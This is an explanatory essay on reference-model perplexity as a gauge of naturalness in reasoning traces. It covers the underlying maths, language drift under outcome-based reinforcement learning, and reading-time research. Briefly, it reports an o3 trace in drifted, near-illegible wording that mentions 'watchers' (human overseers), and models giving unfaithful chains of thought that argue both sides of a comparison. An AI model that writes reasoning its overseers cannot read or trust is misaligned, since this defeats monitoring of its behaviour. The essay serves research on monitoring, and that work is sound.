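# Reference-model perplexity as a measure of naturalness in reasoning traces

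## What the score is and why it is applied to reasoning traces

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts a text. A language model takes the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or, often, part of one. The higher the probabilities it assigns to the tokens that actually follow, the lower the perplexity of the text. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, trace the term to Fred Jelinek's speech-recognition group at IBM. Researchers have usually used perplexity to compare models, scoring the same text with each and preferring the model with the lowest perplexity. On a 1.5-million-word sample of the Wall Street Journal, a model that ignored context had a perplexity of 962, and a model that used the previous two words had a perplexity of 109.

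Perplexity depends on both the model and the text, so it can be used to compare texts as well as models. When many texts are scored with one fixed model, called the reference model, the differences in score come from the texts. Because such models learn mostly from human writing, a low score looks like a sign of naturalness, meaning that a text resembles what people write in the same setting. The texts here are reasoning traces, which are what a model writes before its final answer, also known as its chain of thought.

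### Why the wording of a trace is free to change

Pretraining produces a base model, which learns to write by predicting the next token over a very large body of text. Developers of reasoning models then add reinforcement learning, in which the model (now called the policy) produces many attempts at a problem and training makes the rewarded attempts more probable. In outcome-based reinforcement learning, the reward depends only on the final answer. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard form, in which an automatic verifier returns a reward of 1 if the final answer is exactly correct and 0 otherwise, and training maximizes the expected reward. When the verifier is automatic, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. Some developers add a small reward for keeping the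 reasoning visibly separate from the answer, but this doesn't constrain how the reasoning is worded.

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, show where the freedom comes from. Write $x$ for the problem, $z$ for the trace, $y$ for the correct answer and $\pi$ for the policy. The expected reward on the problem is the probability of ending at $y$ by any route:

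$$\pi(y\mid x)=\sum_z \pi(y\mid x,z)\,\pi(z\mid x)$$

The trace appears only inside the sum. Two policies therefore earn the same reward if they are equally likely to finish on the right answer, even if one writes plain English and the other writes a private shorthand. Sullivan and Koller use this to prove that, for any starting model, a run can exist in which the reward never falls while the policy moves arbitrarily far from human language. Under supervised fine-tuning, that distance has a finite limit because the model is trained to imitate the wording of example traces.

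The theorem concerns what the reward permits, and Sullivan and Koller state explicitly that permitting drift is not the same as causing it. Their experiments with small models nevertheless suggest that drift does arise on tasks the base model cannot already do. Developers can restrain the wording by adding a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Yue and colleagues followed two earlier recipes in omitting this penalty when they compared training algorithms.

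Language drift is a model's movement away from ordinary human usage during training. Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, reprints a sample from OpenAI's model o3 that first appeared in a paper by OpenAI and Apollo Research: "But we may produce disclaim disclaim vantage. Now lighten disclaim overshadow overshadow intangible". Every word is English, and some of the grammar is intact. The passage later mentions "watchers", which Jose connects with other o3 traces where the word means human overseers, so a patient reader might recover part of the sense. But nobody can read millions of traces this closely. Anyone who hopes to monitor a model through its reasoning would therefore want an easy way to detect when the prose starts to degrade, and perplexity takes only one pass through a model and no human labor to compute.

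### Surprisal, perplexity and the quantities around them

The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave it in its context. If $q$ is the reference model and $z_{<t}$ stands for all tokens before position $t$, then

$$s_t=-\log q(z_t\mid z_{<t})$$

A token with probability 1 has a surprisal of zero. With base-2 logarithms, surprisal is measured in bits, and each halving of the probability adds one bit. Natural logarithms are just as common and give the same perplexity.

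The probability of a whole trace is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken in the context of those before it. That product shrinks with every token, so it is useless for comparing texts of different lengths. Perplexity takes the average surprisal per token and undoes the logarithm:

$$\mathrm{PPL}_q(z)=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log q(z_t\mid z_{<t})\right)=q(z_1,\dots,z_N)^{-1/N}$$

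If the reference model gives the four tokens of a trace probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1, their joint probability is 0.01. The surprisals in natural units are about 0.693, 1.386, 0.223 and 2.303. They add up to 4.605 and average 1.151, so the perplexity is the exponential of 1.151, or about 3.16. The fourth root of 1/0.01 gives the same result. The last token contributes half of the total surprisal. If its probability were 0.001 instead of 0.1, the perplexity of the whole trace would be 10.

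A perplexity of 3.16 means that, on average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among slightly more than three tokens. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with a language of three color words. If a model gives each color a probability of one third, its perplexity is exactly 3 on any text in that language. If it instead gives red a probability of 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each, its perplexity on "red red red red blue" is about 1.89, although three continuations are still possible at every step.

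Surprisal and perplexity belong to a particular text. The related terms entropy, cross-entropy and KL divergence belong to the sources that produce texts. For a source $p$ and a scoring model $q$, they are

$$H(p)=-\sum_x p(x)\log p(x)$$

$$H(p,q)=-\sum_x p(x)\log q(x)$$

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=H(p,q)-H(p)$$

Entropy is the average surprisal of a source's output under the source's own probabilities. Cross-entropy is the average surprisal of the same output under another model's probabilities. Cross-entropy is never smaller than entropy. The difference between them, called the KL divergence, is the extra surprisal that comes from scoring with the wrong distribution, and it is zero only if the two distributions are equal.

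KL divergence depends on which distribution generates the data and which one scores it. In a horse race that Jurafsky and Martin borrow from an older textbook, a bettor picks among eight horses with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and, for each of the last four, 1/64. The entropy of the bets is 2 bits. If a scorer treats all eight horses as equally likely, every bet has a surprisal of 3 bits, so the cross-entropy is 3 bits and the KL divergence is 1 bit. If instead the bets are spread evenly and the scorer expects the uneven probabilities, the cross-entropy is 4.25 bits and the entropy is 3 bits, so the divergence is 1.25 bits.

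When a reference model scores a policy's traces, the policy is the source $p$, and the average surprisal over many traces estimates $H(p,q)$, which is the policy's own entropy plus its divergence from the reference model. The score can therefore rise because the policy's writing becomes more varied or because it becomes less like the reference model's, and we can't tell which from the score alone. Sullivan and Koller define language drift using the divergence in the opposite direction, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ from human language to the policy, which roughly measures how badly the policy would predict what people write. A policy that uses only a few stock human phrasings could have drifted a long way by their definition and still produce traces with low perplexity. They also treat the human distribution as impossible to compute, so a real measurement needs a reference model in its place.

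### Scoring a trace, step by step

The procedure is short.

1. Choose the reference model and freeze it. It has to predict text from left to right; perplexity is not well defined for models such as BERT, which fill in masked words using the text on both sides.
2. Decide whether to place the problem in front of the trace as context or to leave it out.
3. Feed in the finished trace. The reference model writes nothing of its own. It computes, at each position, the probability of the token that the policy in fact wrote there.
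4. Record the logarithm of each of those probabilities. Sums of logarithms also avoid a practical trouble, since the product of thousands of small probabilities is too small for a computer to store.
5. Average over the tokens of the trace, change the sign, and exponentiate.

*Perplexity of fixed-length models*, part of Hugging Face's documentation for a software library that runs open models, covers two details of the calculation. First, tokens that serve only as context must stay out of the average, so the code marks them to be ignored; otherwise the wording of the problem would count toward the trace's score. Second, a model can take in only so many tokens at once (1,024 for the largest version of GPT-2), and cutting a long text into separate chunks leaves the first tokens of each chunk with almost no context. The remedy is a window that slides forward with some overlap. On a standard set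 of Wikipedia text, GPT-2 had a perplexity of 19.44 with separate chunks and 16.44 with a window that advanced 512 tokens at a time, yet a results table may well omit this setting. In a long trace, the problem no longer serves as context once the window has moved past it, unless the person scoring repeats it at the start of each window.

The choice of whether to supply the problem in the second step changes what the score means. With the problem supplied, each probability becomes $q(z_t\mid x,z_{<t})$, and the names, quantities and technical terms that the trace repeats from the problem become much easier to predict. Suppose that the fourth token of the earlier example is a surname from the problem. Supplying the problem might raise that token's probability from 0.1 to 0.9. The joint probability would then be 0.09, and the perplexity would fall from 3.16 to about 1.83, even though the trace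 is the same.

If the reference model is not given the problem, it scores the trace as free-standing text, and an unusual topic worsens the score. When the problem is supplied, the model scores the trace as a continuation of it, so fluent prose about some other problem should score worse. Supplying the problem seems the better default because naturalness means resemblance to what people write in the same setting, and Yue and colleagues define the measure this way for responses to mathematics problems. An evaluator cannot compare one policy's traces scored with the problem to another's scored without it.

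### Other quantities called perplexity

Papers on reasoning models also use perplexity for purposes that have little to do with how a trace reads. In *OPERA*, Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2026) train models for creative writing, where no verifier can mark an answer right or wrong. They measure the log-probability of a reference response to the prompt, with the policy's trace as context. Part of the reward counts the steps that contain a word such as "wait" or "but" and also make the reference response more probable. In principle, a trace of gibberish could do well by this measure if it made the reference response more probable. They also compute a perplexity that covers the trace, to choose among candidate continuations when they build training data, but they use the model's own log-probabilities rather than those of an independent reference model.

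In *Stepwise Perplexity-Guided Refinement for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Cui, He and colleagues (2025) use perplexity to shorten reasoning. To prepare training examples, they delete one step of a worked solution, compute the perplexity of the remaining text given the question, restore the step and repeat with the next. The step whose deletion leaves the lowest perplexity is the first candidate for removal. Sometimes a deletion leaves a gap, such as an unexplained figure of 36 in a problem about a class of 40 students, and the method may then merge the step into a neighboring one. The method relies on how perplexity changes between versions of the text, so it does not directly use the level of the score, which is supposed to indicate whether the original solution reads naturally.

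### Naturalness, correctness, faithfulness and legibility

A false proof written in good textbook English can have a lower perplexity than a correct one written in cramped notes. In some settings, though, lower perplexity does go with higher accuracy. When Cui and colleagues removed steps from the worked examples in a prompt, the perplexity of the resulting reasoning correlated with its accuracy at between −0.69 and −0.997 on three kinds of mathematics problem. Those correlations compare versions of a prompt within one narrow task, so they don't justify reading a single trace's perplexity as the probability that its answer is right.

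A reasoning trace is faithful if it accurately describes how the model reached its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) reports asking models whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X. Sometimes a model answered yes to both and gave a coherent-looking argument for each. A reader could follow either argument easily, and such prose need not have high perplexity under a reference model.

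Legibility, which is whether a reader can follow the trace, is the property closest to naturalness and the easiest to confuse with it. Sullivan and Koller quote a line in the style of Anthropic's Claude models, "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", and translate it as "Only owners can merge". A programmer will probably understand the first version immediately, but few would write it. Dense legal boilerplate, by contrast, is natural in its setting but hard for most people to read. In their own experiments, Sullivan and Koller measured legibility directly, by how often other models could guess a policy's answer from part of its trace, and used it as a proxy for drift. Conversely, using perplexity to gauge how readable reasoning is assumes that text a language model predicts well is also easy for people to read.

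## Whether predictable text is easier to read

Psycholinguists have measured the connection between predictability and reading for more than two decades, mostly by timing readers word by word. John Hale (2001) and Roger Levy (2008) developed the leading account, surprisal theory, according to which the effort a reader spends on a word rises in proportion to the word's surprisal. Perplexity depends only on average surprisal, so the theory gives a reason to expect that low-perplexity text takes less effort to read.

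### Why effort should follow the logarithm of probability

As *Towards a Similarity-adjusted Surprisal Theory* (2024) summarizes the argument, a reader already has beliefs about what a sentence means, a new word forces an update to those beliefs, and the size of the update is the effort it takes to understand the word.

Suppose that the beliefs are probabilities over complete analyses of the sentence, and that each analysis $T$ fixes every word. A new word $w_t$ rules out all the analyses that had a different word in that position. The surviving analyses had a combined probability of $P(w_t\mid w_{<t})$, so Bayes' rule divides the probability of each survivor by that number. The KL divergence between the new beliefs and the old ones is then

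$$\sum_T P_{\text{new}}(T)\log\frac{P_{\text{new}}(T)}{P_{\text{old}}(T)}=\log\frac{1}{P(w_t\mid w_{<t})}$$

The right-hand side is the word's surprisal. If a word had a probability of 1/64, each analysis that remains possible becomes 64 times more probable, and the update is 6 bits regardless of what the analyses were about.

*Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time* (Shain, Meister and colleagues, 2024) describes a rival account called the facilitation view. On this view, readers can do some of the work on an expected word in advance, so effort should fall in proportion to the word's raw probability. In an example from the review *Prediction in reading*, a rise in probability from 0.05 to 0.1 reduces effort as much as a rise from 0.5 to 1 if the link is logarithmic, because both are doublings, but only a tenth as much if the link is linear. Some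 researchers have proposed instead that effort rises faster than surprisal. A single very unexpected word would then take more effort than several mildly unexpected ones with the same total surprisal, which might explain why speakers seem to spread information evenly over a sentence.

This dispute matters because perplexity can measure reading effort only if effort rises linearly with surprisal (a logarithmic link to probability). For example, a four-word passage with surprisals of 4, 4, 4 and 4 bits and one with 1, 1, 1 and 13 both average 4 bits, so both have a perplexity of 16. With a logarithmic link, they take the same effort to read. If effort depended on raw probability, the uneven passage would be easier, because three of its words have a probability of one half. If effort grew with the square of surprisal, the uneven passage would take 172 units of effort and the even one 64.

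Under that link, the effort on word $t$ is $a\,s_t+b_t$, where $b_t$ covers everything other than surprisal, such as the word's length. Averaging over the text gives

$$\text{average effort per word}=a\log_2\mathrm{PPL}+\bar b$$

with perplexity computed per word. Each halving of the perplexity should therefore save a fixed amount of effort on the average word, as long as $\bar b$ stays the same.

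### What reading times show

Most of the evidence comes from two methods. In eye tracking, a camera records how long a reader's eyes rest on each word. In self-paced reading, the reader presses a key to bring up each new word.

Smith and Levy (2013) used both eye-tracking and self-paced reading times. *A Quantum-Inspired Analysis of Human Disambiguation Processes* (2024) reports that the eye-tracking times were for part of the Dundee corpus of newspaper text, and the self-paced times were for parts of the Brown corpus, which covers several genres. Smith and Levy found a logarithmic relation between probability and reading time, and estimated that each bit of surprisal added 3.75 milliseconds. They calculated surprisal with an n-gram model, which predicts each word from only the few words before it.

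That work, like most of the research that followed, concerned English speakers reading English. *Testing the Predictions of Surprisal Theory in 11 Languages* (Wilcox, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) extended the test to eleven languages from five families, including Korean, Turkish, Hebrew and Finnish. Between 29 and 54 native speakers of each language had read the same twelve encyclopedia-style articles in translation while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. For each language, the researchers fitted one regression that predicted reading time from the length and frequency of the word and of the two words before it, and another that also included surprisal. They then compared how well the two regressions predicted reading times for words that had not been used to fit them.

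With surprisal from mGPT, a multilingual language model, the larger regression predicted reading times better in all eleven languages. Each extra bit of surprisal added 2 to 4 milliseconds to the time spent on the word itself and up to 2 milliseconds to the time spent on the next word. Models that allowed a curved relationship between surprisal and reading time did no better than linear ones, as the logarithmic account requires.

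The effect is consistent across languages, but it is small. *Lower Perplexity is Not Always Human-Like* (Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues, 2021) analyzed a version of the Dundee corpus in which readers spent an average of 227 milliseconds per word. At that rate, a 1,000-word trace would take almost four minutes to read. By the estimates of Wilcox and colleagues, halving the trace's per-word perplexity would save between 2 and 6 seconds, or at most about 3 percent. Word length and frequency affect reading time separately. Surprisal theory gives a reason to prefer low-perplexity text, but reading time alone would seldom be a strong one.

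Shain and colleagues ran the largest test of the link's shape. They combined six English datasets, totaling over 2.2 million data points, from eye tracking, self-paced reading and a task in which readers had to pick out the correct next word. They took probabilities from five language models, ranging from an n-gram model to GPT-3, and fitted a neural network that could learn a relation of almost any shape and allow for delayed effects. Reading times kept rising for words less probable than about 2 percent, where they should have flattened out if effort depended on raw probability. In direct comparisons over all datasets and models, a straight-line effect of surprisal did better than raw probability and better than versions in which effort rose more slowly or more quickly than surprisal.

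The case against raw probability is strong. Shain and colleagues reanalyzed the experiment that had given it the most support, replacing human guesses with probabilities from GPT-2, and the logarithmic version fitted better. A somewhat steeper curve is harder to rule out. It fitted better in one of the six datasets, and also with surprisal from the two largest models, GPT-J and GPT-3. The researchers discount the result from the large models, partly because those models fitted reading times worse overall and partly because GPT-3 may have seen the test passages in training. They concede that the fit hardly changes over a broad range of curve shapes. A few words with very high surprisal could therefore slow readers more than their share of the average surprisal would suggest.

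### Where language models and readers diverge

Researchers can't directly observe the probabilities a reader assigns to words, so all these studies use a language model's instead. For years, this substitution seemed to become more reliable as models improved, because models with lower perplexity on a body of text also tended to give surprisals that matched people's reading times more closely.

Kuribayashi and colleagues checked the pattern in Japanese. They trained 111 models each in English and Japanese, varying the architecture, the amount of data and the length of training, and compared each model's surprisals with eye-tracking records. In English, the rank correlation between a model's perplexity and its fit to reading times was −0.87, so models that predicted text better also tended to predict reading times better. In Japanese, this held only among the weaker models. Among those with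 a perplexity below 400, the correlation was +0.53, so the models that predicted text better tended to fit reading times worse. The Japanese records had only 6,009 data points, against 214,955 for English, so the exact turning point is not very reliable. Surprisal from every model still helped to predict Japanese reading times.

The same reversal soon appeared in English. Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, tested 17 models from three families, ranging from 124 million to 66 billion parameters. They used self-paced reading times from 181 people who read ten stories, and eye movements from 10 people who read 67 newspaper editorials. Within each family, the fit to reading times got worse with every increase in model size, on both sets of texts. Shain and colleagues likewise found that the smallest GPT-2 fit reading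 times better than GPT-3, which has more than a thousand times as many parameters.

Oh and Schuler traced much of the problem to nouns, adjectives and names. A large model is trained on so much text that it can often predict a minor official's surname or a specialized term that ordinary readers can't, so readers slow down more than the model's surprisal implies. The amount of training seems to matter even more than size. Oh (2023) found in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* that most models of contemporary size matched readers best after about two billion training tokens, then matched them less well with further training.

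*Lower Perplexity is Not Always Human-Like* and similar studies use perplexity to rate models, whereas a trace score uses it to compare texts. The reversal shows that a very capable model's surprisals are a worse estimate of what a human reader expects, which matters when choosing a reference model. It doesn't show, as the title might suggest, that people struggle with low-perplexity text.

*Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (Cotterell, 2026) reviews more recent work that refines this finding and disputes its cause. One group retrained models on data without the test passages and still found the reversal, which is evidence against the idea that large models had simply memorized them. Another group reported that the middle layers of large models stay close to human reading times and that only the final layer, which produces the probabilities, diverges from them.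 That result may help researchers who model reading, but perplexity is calculated from the final layer's probabilities.

#### Sentences that mislead the reader

The discrepancy is larger for garden-path sentences, which lead readers to a wrong analysis of the grammar that later words correct. In "The suspect sent the file deserved a lawyer", most people take "sent" as the main verb and get stuck at "deserved". "The suspect who was sent the file deserved a lawyer" avoids this problem. If surprisal theory fully explains reading times, the extra surprisal of "deserved" in the first version should account for the extra time readers spend on it.

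*Syntactic Surprisal From Neural Models Predicts, But Underestimates, Human Processing Difficulty* (2022) describes the usual test of whether surprisal explains why readers slow down in misleading, or "garden path", sentences. Researchers use ordinary sentences to estimate how many milliseconds each bit of surprisal adds to reading time, then multiply that by the extra surprisal a language model assigns to the words that correct the misreading. Huang and colleagues (2024) are the main source for how far the prediction falls short. According to *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (2026), they found that GPT-2's surprisal at these words was about 4 bits higher in one common type of garden path sentence. At 3.75 milliseconds per bit, that predicts a delay of about 15 milliseconds. Readers slowed far more, and every model tested underestimated the delay. *Syntactic Belief Update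 as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty* (2026) adds that surprisal also does not correctly rank the types of garden path sentence by how hard people find them.

*Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty* attributes the extra time readers spend on garden-path sentences to reanalysis, in which they abandon a grammatical structure they had committed to. That would make surprisal one source of difficulty among several. Alternatively, surprisal theory could be right, and the language models' probabilities could fail to match readers' expectations. *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) supports this possibility by fine-tuning models on garden-path sentences until their surprisals matched human delays both on those sentences and in ordinary text.

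But if researchers may adjust the model until it fits, it is hard to see what result could count against the theory. Cotterell proves that for any pattern of difficulty $d$, some language model has surprisals that match it exactly, up to a constant for each context. This model gives each word a probability proportional to $e^{-d}$. The claim that difficulty follows surprisal under *some* language model therefore fits any data. To make the claim testable, researchers have to choose the model on independent grounds, such as what is known about human memory. Cotterell also notes that the fine-tuned models still failed to reproduce the extra difficulty people generally have with clauses such as "the book that the professor wrote", compared with "the professor who wrote the book".

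A fixed reference model makes the claim that predictable text is easier to read testable, because nobody adjusts the model to fit the readers of the traces. However, its surprisals can misestimate how hard the text is for those readers, and the garden-path studies suggest that the errors are largest where the grammar is hardest.

### Difficult constructions in machine-written text

The classic reading studies used texts written by people. *EMTeC* (2024) records the eye movements of 107 native English speakers as they read passages generated by three language models in six genres. The models chose words by five different procedures, so the passages can differ in predictability for reasons other than topic. The corpus also includes the models' scores for the words they chose, so researchers can test whether surprisal predicts reading time for machine-written text as it does for human prose.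 The corpus came out in August, before reasoning models were in wide use.

*Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (Clark, Martin and Mahowald, 2026) examined text from current models. It counted constructions that earlier experiments had connected with slow or effortful reading, but did not test readers.

| Feature | Example from a model's reply | Why it may slow a reader |
|---|---|---|
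| Rare word sequences | "verified red against" | Unpredictable words take longer to read |
| Long distance between grammatically linked words | "A cat who can always get up and away is" | The reader must hold "cat" in memory until "is" |
| Object relative clause without "that" | "the job you hate" | The object comes before the verb, and no word marks the start of the clause |
| Three or more stacked nouns | "horror movie soundtrack generator" | The reader has to work out which nouns belong together |
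| Noun used as a verb | "calendar it" | The reader must reassign the word's part of speech |
| Inanimate subject with a verb for living things | "this asymmetry bites" | The subject clashes with what the verb leads the reader to expect |

They measured the rarity of word sequences by the rate of word pairs that never occur in a reference body of text and by perplexity under a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it. The perplexity used to score traces differs because it comes from a modern reference model, which predicts each word from all the preceding text and may assign a high probability to a phrase that is unlikely under a trigram model.

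The researchers collected text from 14 models. Nine were at or near the frontier, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Z.ai and Moonshot AI, and five were small open models at different stages of training. Twelve of the models held casual conversations on ten topics with a simulated user. The nine larger models also looked for bugs in five software projects. All 14 wrote persuasive essays on seven school assignments, 980 in total.

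Clark and colleagues compared the models' chat with film and television subtitles, their coding answers with posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, and their essays with 2,934 high-scoring essays by American students in grades 6 to 12 on the same assignments. All nine large models used inanimate subjects with verbs for living things more often than people did, and also used more rare word sequences. In conversation, most of them also put linked words farther apart and used more stacked nouns and more object relatives without "that".

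For inanimate subjects and rare word sequences, only the essays allow a direct comparison between models and people. The human essays were written by schoolchildren, and the models were not told to write like them, so part of the difference may be between adolescent and adult prose. Subtitles are also a loose human baseline for chat, because film dialogue is shorter and less informative than a chat response such as advice about renting a flat.

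Clark and colleagues also made a comparison that doesn't depend on a human baseline. They machine-translated each sentence into Japanese and back into English, which changes the wording but keeps most of the meaning. If a feature is rarer in the resulting paraphrases, the original had it even though another wording was available. For almost all of the large models, rare word sequences were more common in the originals than in the paraphrases. With a few exceptions, the originals also had more nouns used as verbs, more inanimate subjects and more object relatives without "that". The originals had fewer object relatives with "that" than the paraphrases did. The differences were smaller in the essays, where stacked nouns changed significantly for only two models.

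As Clark and colleagues acknowledge, machine translation itself favors common wording, so it would make many texts look plainer. But the same procedure barely changed the writing of the small models (the Llama models and the Olmo base model), so the translator's bias can't explain the whole effect. Within the Olmo family, the effect grew from the base model to the version trained to follow instructions, and again to the version trained to reason. This fits the idea that later training introduces the difficult constructions, although the three versions differ in more than one way. The trend among frontier models is mixed, with Claude Opus 5.5 scoring lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, on 19 of 21 comparisons.

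#### A pressure toward shorter sentences

Clark and colleagues suspect that RLVR is responsible. Limits on context length encourage models to use fewer tokens, and a reward for correct answers doesn't penalize text that takes longer to read.

They tested part of this explanation by training a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to turn structured descriptions of events into sentences. Each event allowed two correct wordings, and in three of the four constructions one wording was a token shorter, as in "knew the answer was wrong" and "knew that the answer was wrong". The reward subtracted a penalty of $\lambda$ for each token. In half of the 24 runs, a further penalty with weight $\beta$ held the policy near the starting model. If both wordings are correct and differ by $\Delta$ tokens, the ideal policy $\pi^*$ satisfies

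$$\log\frac{\pi^*(\text{short})}{\pi^*(\text{long})}=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{short})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{long})}+\frac{\lambda\Delta}{\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model. With $\beta=0.04$, a length penalty of 0.01 per token multiplies the odds of the one-token-shorter wording by about 1.3, and a penalty of 0.1 multiplies them by about 12. Without the restraining penalty, the formula has no solution, and only the length of training limits the shift.

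The runs were consistent with this. With no restraint, any length penalty made the policy drop "that" more than 98 percent of the time in the constructions it was trained on. With neither a restraint nor a length penalty, the preference varied from 0 to 100 percent between runs, so reinforcement learning alone did not push it in a consistent direction. The tendency to drop "that" also spread to constructions outside the training set, such as "sure (that)" and "so (that)", but only one of four unrelated choices shifted, and only without the restraint.

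People are more likely to include "that" when the next words are hard to predict, and always dropping it removes this help. The garden-path example also arises from an omission, since including "who was" would have prevented the misreading. This suggests a specific weakness in perplexity. Compressed prose may leave out the small words that guide a reader through the grammar, and model surprisal underestimates how much difficulty the resulting confusion causes.

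In the experiment, a length penalty produced this change in a small model on an artificial task. The idea that it also explains the style of frontier models is still a conjecture. Clark and colleagues also analyzed only final replies, which developers train at least partly to please readers. Outcome-based training does less to keep reasoning traces readable, so they seem likely to contain the same constructions at least as often, but Clark and colleagues did not test this.

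### From single words to a whole argument

Reading-time studies support the claim that people reading ordinary prose take slightly longer on words with higher surprisal, when word length and frequency are held constant. Treating a trace's perplexity as a sign that people can follow it requires much stronger assumptions, because these studies measure reading time on individual words rather than understanding of a whole trace.

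The regressions explain why a reader slows down at one word and speeds up at another within a text. Using them to compare whole texts assumes that the same relation holds between texts. If the texts are otherwise equal, averaging the logarithmic link over each one implies that lower perplexity goes with faster reading. But traces from two policies may differ in sentence length, vocabulary and subject at once. *EMTeC* could be used to compare machine-written passages directly, though extending any result to long mathematical traces would require another assumption.

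Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, compared reading times from 470 people with word statistics from six very large bodies of text. Reading time correlated most strongly with a word's frequency and with its probability given only the previous word. The correlations weakened steadily as the probabilities took more preceding words into account. The researchers also followed neural models through training and found that the models predicted reading times best around the point where their predictions most resembled these simple statistics.

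Michaelov and Levy attribute this to timing. A reader's first look at a word usually lasts less than 250 milliseconds, and the brain must start planning the next eye movement well before that look ends, when it has probably not finished combining the previous word with the rest of the sentence. The decision to move on must therefore often depend on a shallow impression of the context. Other experiments show that distant context does affect reading, which Michaelov and Levy don't deny. But if they are right about ordinary prose, first-look times are weak evidence of whether the reader has connected a step in an argument with a premise on the previous page.

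Surprisal also predicts reading times better for some readers than for others. *STRUCTURALCOST* (2026) sorted participants by reading speed and measured how well model surprisal correlated with their reading times on verbs. For neural models, the correlation was 0.36 to 0.40 for medium and slow readers but only 0.15 to 0.22 for fast ones. People with high working memory were both faster and more accurate, and surprisal fitted their reading times worst, so the fast readers were not just skimming. Experts who review reasoning traces may well belong to this group, in which case surprisal would be a poor guide even to their reading speed.

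People following an argument also go back when they get lost, to look up a definition, check a sum or reread a whole paragraph. As Cotterell points out, standard surprisal theory makes a word's difficulty depend only on the words before it, and extending it to these backward movements is an open problem. Wilcox and colleagues did find an effect of surprisal on the total time spent on a word, which includes rereading, but their participants read short encyclopedia articles rather than proofs.

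A predictable sentence can be quick to read but still take a long time to check. Mathematicians often write "The remaining case follows by symmetry," so the sentence should have low perplexity under a reference model, and a reader will finish it in a second or two. Checking whether the case does follow may take an hour. If it doesn't, the sentence's perplexity and reading time may still be normal.

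Researchers would have to time people reading long arguments and then test their comprehension to learn how ease of reading relates to understanding. The relation is uncertain even for single sentences. Shain and colleagues describe the connection between difficulty measured during reading and judgments made afterward as "currently poorly understood". In one earlier study they discuss, judgments of sentence acceptability gave clear evidence that very surprising words have an outsized effect, but reading times for natural text were equivocal. A reader's opinion of a finished passage may therefore depend more on its most surprising words than average surprisal does.

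## What a low score means, and why machine text often scores lower than human prose

A policy's traces can have low perplexity without reading like human writing. They may closely match the reference model's predictions, or they may use only a few very predictable phrases. Both lower the average surprisal, and a short identity separates their contributions.

### Variety and mismatch

Let $p$ be the source of the traces and $q$ the reference model, and treat each complete trace $z$ as one outcome. Since the KL divergence is the cross-entropy minus the entropy, the average surprisal of the traces is

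$$H(p,q)=H(p)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$$

The entropy $H(p)$ measures how varied the source's writing is. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) reports an entropy of 7.18 nats (natural-log units) for the text of *King Lear*, compared with 0.69 for a document of the same length that repeats only two words. The KL divergence measures the mismatch between the source and the reference model. If the reference model is also given the problem, the identity holds for each problem separately.

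The identity is exact for whole traces, as long as the total includes the surprisal of the trace ending where it does. It is only approximate for per-token scores when traces differ in length. Suppose half of a policy's traces have 100 tokens at 1 bit each and the other half have 1,000 tokens at 2 bits each. Dividing the average total surprisal of 1,050 bits by the average length of 550 tokens gives 1.91 bits per token, which equals the sum of entropy and divergence divided by the average length. Averaging the traces' individual per-token scores gives 1.5 bits instead.

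A toy case shows how the two terms can pull apart. Suppose that the reference model expects one of four words at every position, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Four sources write with these words, each choosing every word independently:

| How the source chooses words | Entropy (bits) | KL divergence (bits) | Average surprisal (bits) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the reference model's probabilities | 1.75 | 0 | 1.75 | 3.36 |
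| With those probabilities squared and rescaled | 1.19 | 0.18 | 1.36 | 2.57 |
| The likeliest word every time | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| All four words equally often | 2 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 4.76 |

The source that repeats one word has the lowest perplexity, although it diverges most from the reference model. The source that uses all four words equally often has the highest perplexity but only a quarter of that divergence. Ranking the sources by perplexity would put the one that exactly matches the reference model third.

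### Why human prose often scores higher

A language model learns by lowering the average surprisal of its training text. Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022), in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, note that this is equivalent to minimizing the KL divergence from the text to the model, up to a constant, which is the entropy of the text. Better training can therefore shrink the mismatch between people and the reference model, but it can't bring the average surprisal of human prose below its entropy. People choose different words for the same thought, and no model can predict all those choices.

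This lower limit doesn't apply to machine text. If the reference model generates the text from its own unchanged probabilities, the mismatch is zero and the average surprisal equals the model's entropy. Human prose scores higher if its entropy plus its mismatch exceeds the model's entropy. This usually happens but isn't guaranteed, because a model that spreads its probability over too many odd continuations could have higher entropy than human prose.

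The method of choosing tokens can widen the gap. Lowering the temperature below 1 makes likely tokens even more likely. A temperature of 0.5, used in the second row of the table, squares the probabilities and rescales them. Top-k sampling considers only the $k$ most likely tokens at each step, while top-p (or nucleus) sampling considers only the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability exceeds $p$. All these methods tend to reduce variety. In the table, the lower temperature increases the source's divergence from the reference model but reduces its entropy by more, so perplexity falls from 3.36 to 2.57.

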